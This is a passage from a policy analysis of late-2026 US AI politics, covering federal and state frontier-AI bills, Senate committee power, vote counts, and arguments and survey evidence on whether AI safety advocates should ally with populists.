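Trahan's other main change narrows the bill's preemption of state law. The original would have replaced state frontier AI laws, while the new version would override only those weaker than the federal rules. This should please the unions and consumer groups that had criticized the June draft, since states could still set stricter rules. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him. That would give her a stronger bill, but she would lose a Republican co-author just before a Congress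 in which any bill needs Republican votes in the Senate.

The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus might help her find some in the House. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) announced it on 19 November, and seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans. Its founders warn of catastrophic misuse and loss of control, and want "targeted" solutions that do not endanger innovation (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). When an AI system causes an incident, the caucus plans to gather developers, officials and independent experts to brief Congress. A caucus is a voluntary group, so it can't issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor.

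### Frontier laws in the states

While Congress debated, three states passed frontier AI laws:

- **California.** The law enacted in September 2025 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest, with over $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a safety plan and follow it. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks. Scott Wiener, then a state senator, wrote it.
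- **New York.** The RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish safety plans, and gives them 72 hours to report incidents. It takes effect in January 2027. Bores was its lead sponsor.
- **Illinois.** Trahan's office listed the state's frontier safety law with the other two among those the original federal bill would have replaced. The law firm DLA Piper thinks the June draft borrowed from all three, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which suggests that Illinois regulates similar companies in a similar way.

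The California and New York laws are binding, but they mainly require disclosure. A developer does not need either state's approval to train or release a model. Both laws are therefore weaker than the licensing plan in Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 framework, which did not pass.

Wiener and Bores, technology specialists with close ties to AI safety advocates, do not fit the description of populists well. Populists contributed mainly by helping to defeat the ban on state AI laws in July 2025, which left both men's states free to pass such laws. Wiener won a House seat in November with Public First's support and wants federal safety standards, independent verification and fines for violations.

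### Sanders's speech and his committee

In his Senate speech on 1 December, Sanders called the 46 successful ballot measures "an unmistakable message" to Congress and cited them in support of the pause on advanced AI and the ban on superintelligence that he and Casar had proposed in September. The votes are good evidence that many communities do not want an unrestricted data center nearby, but not that the same people would support imprisoning a researcher for building a superintelligence.

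The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) makes a related objection to his call for a national ban on data centers. It accepts that towns may refuse a data center but argues that their refusals don't justify a federal ban. The objection is fair for land use, but a superintelligence could harm people far from the town that hosts it, so local consent cannot settle whether a company should build a superintelligence.

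Sanders also compared AI with a toy that injures children and a restaurant that makes its customers sick, either of which the authorities would investigate or shut down. In both examples, the authorities act after people have been harmed. A new drug would be a closer comparison for his ban, because a company must show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it.

He is expected to chair the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, which oversees the Food and Drug Administration, along with wages, working hours, schools and public health. A committee chair sets the agenda, calls hearings and decides which bills the committee votes on, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026).

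As chair, Sanders could hold votes and hearings on jobs. Hawley and Warner's layoff-reporting bill went to this committee in 2025, and he could bring it to a vote if they reintroduce it. He could also bring up his own bill for a 32-hour work week. He could call the heads of AI laboratories to explain their plans for replacing workers, then ask them about losing control of their systems. The committee can compel testimony if enough members vote to do so. In 2024, when Sanders last chaired it, the committee subpoenaed the head of a bankrupt hospital chain, and the Senate held the executive in contempt after he failed to appear.

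The committee has much less power over the models themselves. It could write rules for AI in medicine, and its responsibility for public health might extend to laboratories that could make a pathogen designed with AI. But the Senate sent Hawley's frontier testing bill to the Commerce Committee, which Maria Cantwell is expected to chair, and a general rule on training would probably go there too. Sanders could offer his ban as a floor amendment to another bill, but chairing the committee would not entitle him to a Senate vote on it.

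His new position therefore makes the economic half of his program easier to advance. In January he could advance a bill on layoffs himself, while the superintelligence ban would depend on Cantwell, Schumer and perhaps a select committee that he has not endorsed. He could still prioritize the ban in negotiations by offering to support other senators' bills in exchange for a vote on it.

### Hawley in the minority

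Hawley will no longer chair the two subcommittees where he held hearings on chatbots, surveillance pricing and rogue agents. In September he used the subcommittee on disaster management to open an investigation of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, as Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported. A Democratic chair will decide whether to continue it.

He may lose less than other Republicans, because he has nearly always worked with Democrats. Blumenthal can reintroduce the testing bill and Murphy the agent liability bill, and their party will control the calendar. The new Judiciary chair, probably Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island, will decide whether to take up the GUARD Act again.

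In April, Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) judged the GUARD Act, Hawley's child-safety bill, the most likely of the current AI bills to become law. The article listed 12 co-sponsors, four of them Republicans. The bill would have 61 votes if Hawley and those four Republicans are in the new Senate and every Democrat supports it. Hawley was the only Republican sponsor of his frontier AI testing bill, so it is much further from the support it needs.

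### Votes for a frontier limit

A majority can pass a bill, but in the Senate it usually takes 60 votes to end debate first. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every member votes and every Democrat agrees, a frontier limit would need these numbers of Republicans:

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
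| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |

Four Republicans could plausibly support a narrow bill, though a ban on superintelligence would go much further. Hawley wants testing and liability, and Kennedy wants a shutdown mechanism. Cruz has said he hopes both parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk". In September he expressed interest in a bill by the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would have developers test models with government experts for nuclear and biological dangers.

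Some Democrats may not support the ban either. Hickenlooper, for example, prioritizes outside evaluations and clear rules that hold companies accountable, which fall well short of a ban. If eight Democrats opposed the ban, its supporters would need 12 Republicans to end debate and 19 to override a veto.

Sanders could get a wealth-sharing tax on AI companies through the Senate with a simple majority by using reconciliation, the procedure Republicans used for the 2025 budget bill. His ban on a kind of AI would probably need 60 votes, because its effect on the budget would be incidental. Trump could veto either measure.

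Large bipartisan majorities do support help with electricity bills. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a permitting bill that would protect households from energy and transmission costs caused by data centers. That is more than the 67 votes needed to override a veto, but voting to begin work on a popular bill does not commit a Republican to opposing the president on a veto.

Supporters of a frontier limit might do better to attach it to a law that Trump wants to sign. In November lawmakers were trying to add restrictions on chip exports to the annual defense bill, and both Johnson and Jeffries supported this. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese companies from using them remotely. It was much closer to Bannon's quarantine than to Sanders's ban and would not limit what American companies could build.

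## Whether populist allies help or hinder limits on frontier AI: the arguments and the survey evidence

Safety advocates, who campaign mainly against catastrophic AI risks, do not have the votes for a limit on frontier AI, and they disagree about whether to seek those votes among populists. An alliance would mean campaigning with people concerned chiefly about job losses, children's use of chatbots or noisy data centers, and backing some of their demands. Supporters of an alliance think a distant danger will never persuade enough voters on its own. Opponents expect the populists to leave the alliance once Congress gives them what they want.

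### Grievances that people already feel

In March 2026 a protest called Stop the AI Race brought at most a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's office in San Francisco, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Alex McCoy, who builds coalitions on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that rich men discussing extinction would never draw a crowd. He expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers, because the people AI is already hurting will fight hardest. He thinks safety advocates need allies because they cannot match the industry's money.

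McCoy doesn't think this changes the subject. He calls those complaints symptoms and says the disease is an unaccountable group of investors and executives gathering too much power. This diagnosis fits Hawley's fears better than Bengio's, because more accountable executives would not necessarily know how to control a superintelligence.

Grievances that people feel directly also last. A family with a high electricity bill is reminded of it every month, whereas nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics and is the most persistent critic of the alliance, makes the second point in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He uses it to argue against a popular safety movement, since its members could not tell whether they were winning.

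A former congressman from southern Virginia who ran for the House again in 2026 said in The New Republic that he had planned to avoid AI for the first few months of his campaign, but voters asked about it at every event in the first week. Parents wanted to protect their children from addiction and self-harm, and teachers wondered which skills were still worth teaching. A 73-year-old watermelon grower complaining about the price of diesel brought up "rogue bots" that might kill everyone. The candidate thinks safety advocates have made a broad coalition harder to build by focusing narrowly on extinction.

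These are a candidate's anecdotes, and people who come to town halls care more about politics than most. But they show that a voter can have all these worries at once. The candidate put national safety standards first among the four things he said voters want, ahead of safe products, a say in local decisions and jobs, so a populist platform can give limits on frontier AI a prominent place.

Shakeel Hashim is less confident. In Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, he calls safety "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. He still thinks populism may be the only way to get concerns about extinction heard, because he considers strict rules negotiated by experts even less likely.

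### Allies in both parties

Pause advocates are also encouraged by the support of politicians as far apart as Sanders and Hawley. If people in both parties want a frontier limit, neither party can easily dismiss it as the other's cause, and it is more likely to survive a change of government. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that a populist movement against AI will grow regardless. Its proposed slogan, "AI by the people, for the people", could appeal to both Democrats and Republicans.

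In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht replies that this is the wrong kind of bipartisanship, a horseshoe in which the two ends of the political spectrum meet and the center is missing. Earlier ideas that Sanders and Hawley shared, such as a cap on credit card interest, made little progress in Congress, and he argues that such alliances rarely reach 60 votes in the Senate. A moderate who wants to look friendly to technology can easily do so by condemning a pause. Leicht writes that Warner and the Pennsylvania Democrat John Fetterman attacked the data center moratorium within hours of its introduction. Warner had introduced the layoff-reporting bill with Hawley only months earlier, so working with a populist on jobs had not made him any friendlier to a construction ban.

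Republicans face an extra difficulty. Leicht pointed out in *AI & Jobs* in 2025 that turning against AI would split their alliance with technology donors while the party was in power.

Radical bills might also help by making moderate ones look reasonable, which political scientists call the radical flank effect. This requires moderates who want roughly the same thing by gentler means, and Leicht saw none in March 2026, when moderate Democrats were rejecting the idea of a pause altogether. *contra leicht on ai pauses*, a pause advocate's reply, argues that calling for an international pause spreads awareness of the danger and builds support for other policies that address it, not just for a weaker pause.

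The FRONTIER Act is some evidence against Leicht's view. Obernolte and Trahan, neither of them radical, proposed it four months after the moratorium bill, and it would create a power to suspend dangerous models. But Obernolte had wanted Congress to take up AI since early 2025, and the Hugging Face attack happened in the same month the Act was proposed, so Sanders may have had no influence on it.

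### What would survive the bargaining

Leicht's most serious objection is that the coalition would probably give up the provisions safety advocates need most when it has to compromise on a law. Groups that care about jobs, the environment and inequality have bigger lobbies and more voters than groups that care about catastrophe. The law might make it harder to release a model without restricting how the company uses it internally. Politicians would want a victory before the presidential primaries and would not wait for difficult provisions, especially an enforceable treaty.

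Suppose, to use invented numbers, that safety advocates working alone have a 10% chance of getting a law through Congress, and that such a law has an 80% chance of restricting internal use. Their chance of winning that restriction is 8%. If an alliance with populists raised the chance of a law to 30% but cut the chance that it included the restriction to 20%, the overall chance of winning the restriction would fall to 6%. If the law had a 30% chance of including it, the overall chance would be 9%, and the alliance would be worthwhile.

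The alliance in this example also produces a law without the restriction 24% of the time, compared with 2% for advocates working alone. Leicht counts such laws as harmful because he thinks that if only the United States paused, the chips, capital and researchers would move to countries where American voters have no influence. But these laws would be a benefit to the safety advocates who, according to *contra leicht on ai pauses*, would gladly accept the slowdown from a data center moratorium by itself.

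The same reply predicts that the national security establishment would oppose an American pause without a treaty, and that the president would either veto it or negotiate an international pause. In his response, posted with the reply, Leicht seems right to call this prediction too specific to rely on. It requires officials strong enough to delay a popular law for months or years, but not strong or interested enough to defeat it.

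Much of the disagreement comes from differing views of how dangerous the present course is. Leicht thinks AI development is going better than anyone could reasonably have expected, because several private companies lead it, democracies control most of the supply chain, and shortages of computing power limit its speed. People who share this view have a lot to lose from a clumsy law, while those who expect the race to end in extinction have much less to lose and will accept a very flawed law if it gains time.

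A movement may also keep pressing a demand after it is outdated. Leicht writes that the Leave campaign in Britain united people with very different complaints behind a single policy, but that nobody could have moved them all to another one. Safety policy has to change as the technology does. In September 2025 he cited a training threshold of around 10²⁵ operations as a demand that had already become unworkable. A year later the House version of the Sanders and Casar bill used that threshold for its pause.

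Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, concedes that such coalitions are good at blocking policies. Nashville musicians and "War Room" listeners could defeat the ban on state AI laws in 2025 without agreeing on anything else, but to pass a law they have to agree on its text.

Some supporters of an alliance admit that easier demands may win out over broader ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should begin with jobs and children and then demand broader rules. Anger about a teenager's suicide could lead to mandatory testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into environmental policy. But they warn that a campaign could stall at age restrictions on chatbots,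 which make up most of the GUARD Act.

### Credibility and changes of leader

Alliances with populists can damage safety organizations' reputations. Leicht expects opponents to blame every safety organization for a popular movement's worst moments, because few outsiders can tell the groups apart. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, already had such a moment after it hired John Sherman, a video producer who wanted to reach ordinary people through their worries about children and data centers. A little over two weeks later, it parted ways with him after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the language.

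Violence followed in April 2026, when someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages in the online forum of PauseAI, a protest group that condemned the attack. *AI populism's warning shots* describes how, that same month, an Indiana councilman who had approved a data center found bullet holes and a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS" at his door. Two incidents do not show that popular campaigning causes violence. Transformer suggests that organized politics may give angry people an alternative to violence, and notes that decades of climate campaigning did not lead to a wave of attacks on oil executives.

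Leicht predicts that once people worry about AI and jobs, they will blame AI for unemployment whatever its cause. But exaggerated economic claims could also undermine other warnings about AI. If unemployment stays low, a voter who remembers that Sanders's staff said 97 million jobs were at risk may discount his warnings about losing control of AI, although the evidence for the two claims is separate.

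Sanders's economic record can also make his warnings more believable. In a comment on Hashim's article, the newsletter One Thousand Means argues that nobody suspects Sanders of talking about extinction to promote the industry's products. By that account, his attention to electricity bills and the environment makes people willing to listen to him about superintelligence when they would not listen to a researcher with ties to Anthropic.

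But the argument gets a hearing because of Sanders, who turned 85 in September 2026. Hashim expects him to hand the leadership of left-wing populism to Ocasio-Cortez. When they announced the data center bill, Sanders spoke at length about extinction, while she used the word "existential" for immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs. If their followers care more about the leader than the argument, concern about superintelligence could fade when Sanders retires.

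The distrust is mutual. Sanders's adviser Faiz Shakir accused established safety groups of "coziness around AI development" and contrasted them with people committed to a pause.

### Critics who call extinction talk hype

Some critics of the industry, many of them on the left, don't want the coalition to raise extinction at all. In 2023 Alex Hanna and Emily Bender asked readers of Scientific American to focus on real harms over "end-of-humanity hype". That year the editors of Nature complained about "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers. Like Acemoglu, such critics think the warnings help companies attract investment. They also argue that the warnings distract from biased software and lost jobs.

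*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes each step of this argument. It argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, since its release made people both more excited and more afraid. Even if the warnings attracted money, more investment would not necessarily stop governments from addressing present harms. The paper accepts one version of the complaint, that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves may well be a distraction.

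The hype argument matters to an alliance mostly as a clue to what potential allies believe. Leicht observes that people who dislike AI often think it is a scam, and someone who thinks so has no obvious reason to ban superintelligence. Blix, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, instead treats AI as a set of political projects and argues that removing the hype would solve hardly any of the problems they cause. Someone who accepts this could support a frontier limit to weaken the companies without believing that superintelligence is near, but might also be content with a law that weakened them in some other way.

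### Whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

Researchers can test the claim that extinction talk distracts people. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

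Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI threatening humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. For consistency, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

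The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses the researchers tested. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
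| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

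The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe but, on the whole, no less worried about present harms. Only the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment suggests distraction, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in that third experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the hype critics' complaint, but it does not settle what happens in institutions. A Senate committee has limited time for hearings, so it cannot attend to two concerns at once as easily as a voter can. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that discusses the experiments, notes that they leave open how extinction talk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

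Leicht's fear is also the reverse of the one Hoes and Gilardi examined. He worries that a focus on jobs and children will lead lawmakers to leave extinction risk out of a law. A result about extinction headlines cannot show whether he is right, because the danger he describes comes from lobbying and deadlines and could arise even if every voter cared as much about extinction as about jobs and children.

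### What moves people to act

Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages would make 1,063 Americans most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In October 2025, each participant answered 15 questions, each asking them to choose the most and least compelling of four messages. A typical participant saw each message about three times.

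Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, and inequality and mental health did poorly. Extinction came last overall, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The three messages about children performed more evenly than those on any other theme, which suggests that campaigners would be unlikely to choose a weak message on that subject.

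The method only ranks messages against one another. Someone who finds all 18 persuasive still has to call some of them the least compelling, so warnings about extinction may still persuade people even though they ranked last. Several of the researchers work for organizations that campaign on AI or run campaigns for others, and the result fits their strategy, though that does not make it wrong.

People may also choose a message in a survey and do nothing afterward. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring action with an experiment that gave 11,418 participants in the United States, Germany and Italy the chance to sign real petitions on Change.org. Political arguments about the economic effects of AI and automation moved participants' policy preferences in the expected direction but made them less likely to take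 political action. Support for the most extreme petitions also fell.

That is a problem for anyone who hopes that anger about jobs will lead to mass protests. The two studies may be compatible, since a jobs message can be the best of several and still discourage people once it becomes part of a political fight. The focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe suggest something similar. Participants cared deeply about their jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

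Neither study measured whether hearing about jobs or children makes someone more willing to pause advanced AI or ban superintelligence. A parent moved by the death of a teenager might sign a petition for the GUARD Act without supporting either limit. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to receive a message about jobs, children or extinction, or no message, then ask everyone about the same ban. They could also ask whether participants would accept a fund for displaced workers instead of the ban, which would help measure how many supporters the ban might lose if Congress created the fund.

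### What voters in each party say they want

The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June for its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). Most preferred measures for deploying AI safely to either an outright ban or no regulation. The institute warns of catastrophic risks from superintelligence, so it had no obvious reason to understate support for a ban.

This seems to conflict with the large majorities for some form of ban in the Data for Progress and Future of Life Institute polls, but the questions differ. A voter can want companies to deploy today's AI safely and also want nobody to build a superintelligence. The number of options matters too, because a person who would choose a ban over no action may prefer a safety test to both.

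Polls that report results by party mostly cover broader subjects. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) and Napolitan News Service (2026) asked about regulation in general. Fox News (2026) asked about working with other countries, and an AI Policy Institute poll reported in the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* asked about reviewing models.

| Position | All | Democrats | Republicans |
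|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 65% | 77% | 53% |
| Government should formally review the most advanced models before wide release (Miami Herald) | 68% | 76% | 64% |
| Light regulation is a bigger risk than strict rules that might let China lead (Napolitan News Service) | 43% | 42% | 48% |
| The U.S. should coordinate with other countries on AI (Fox News) | 51% | about 60% | about 40% |

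Majorities in both parties favor reviewing models before release, which would limit frontier AI if reviewers could block a release. Republicans were also slightly more likely than Democrats to see light regulation as a greater risk than China leading in AI, though nearly a quarter of all voters were unsure. That gives Hawley and other Republicans who support regulation more room to pursue it than Trump's position suggests.

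The parties disagree about foreign cooperation. Republicans who favor a safety review may still reject the treaty that Sanders wants, and Leicht considers an enforceable treaty essential to any pause worth having. Bannon's plan to cut China off fits Republican views better. An alliance between Sanders and Bannon might therefore agree more easily on domestic testing than on an international ban.

### Support without priority

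Polls show what voters would accept, but a senator who votes against a popular measure loses little if people choose their candidate for other reasons. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States. Without prompting, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, even though majorities said they worried about its effects on jobs and relationships.

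AI has since become more important to American voters. *contra leicht on ai pauses* cites research by the polling firm Blue Rose that found it rising faster than any other issue. Voters in the November exit poll still ranked the economy and several other issues above AI.

Neither party had established itself as the one to trust on AI. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters that The Washington Times (2026) reported in March, 57% said AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and a third considered both parties inadequate on the subject. A politician in either party could still win those voters over by proposing limits on frontier AI or something else.

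Populists are well placed to make AI a higher priority for voters, because they can connect it to rent, wages and children. But doing so also makes those grievances a higher priority. A Republican senator can respond to anger about electricity bills with something like the Ratepayer Protection Act. To make the same senator vote for a review of frontier models, voters would have to care enough about the models to punish a refusal, and support from 64% of Republicans does not show that they would.
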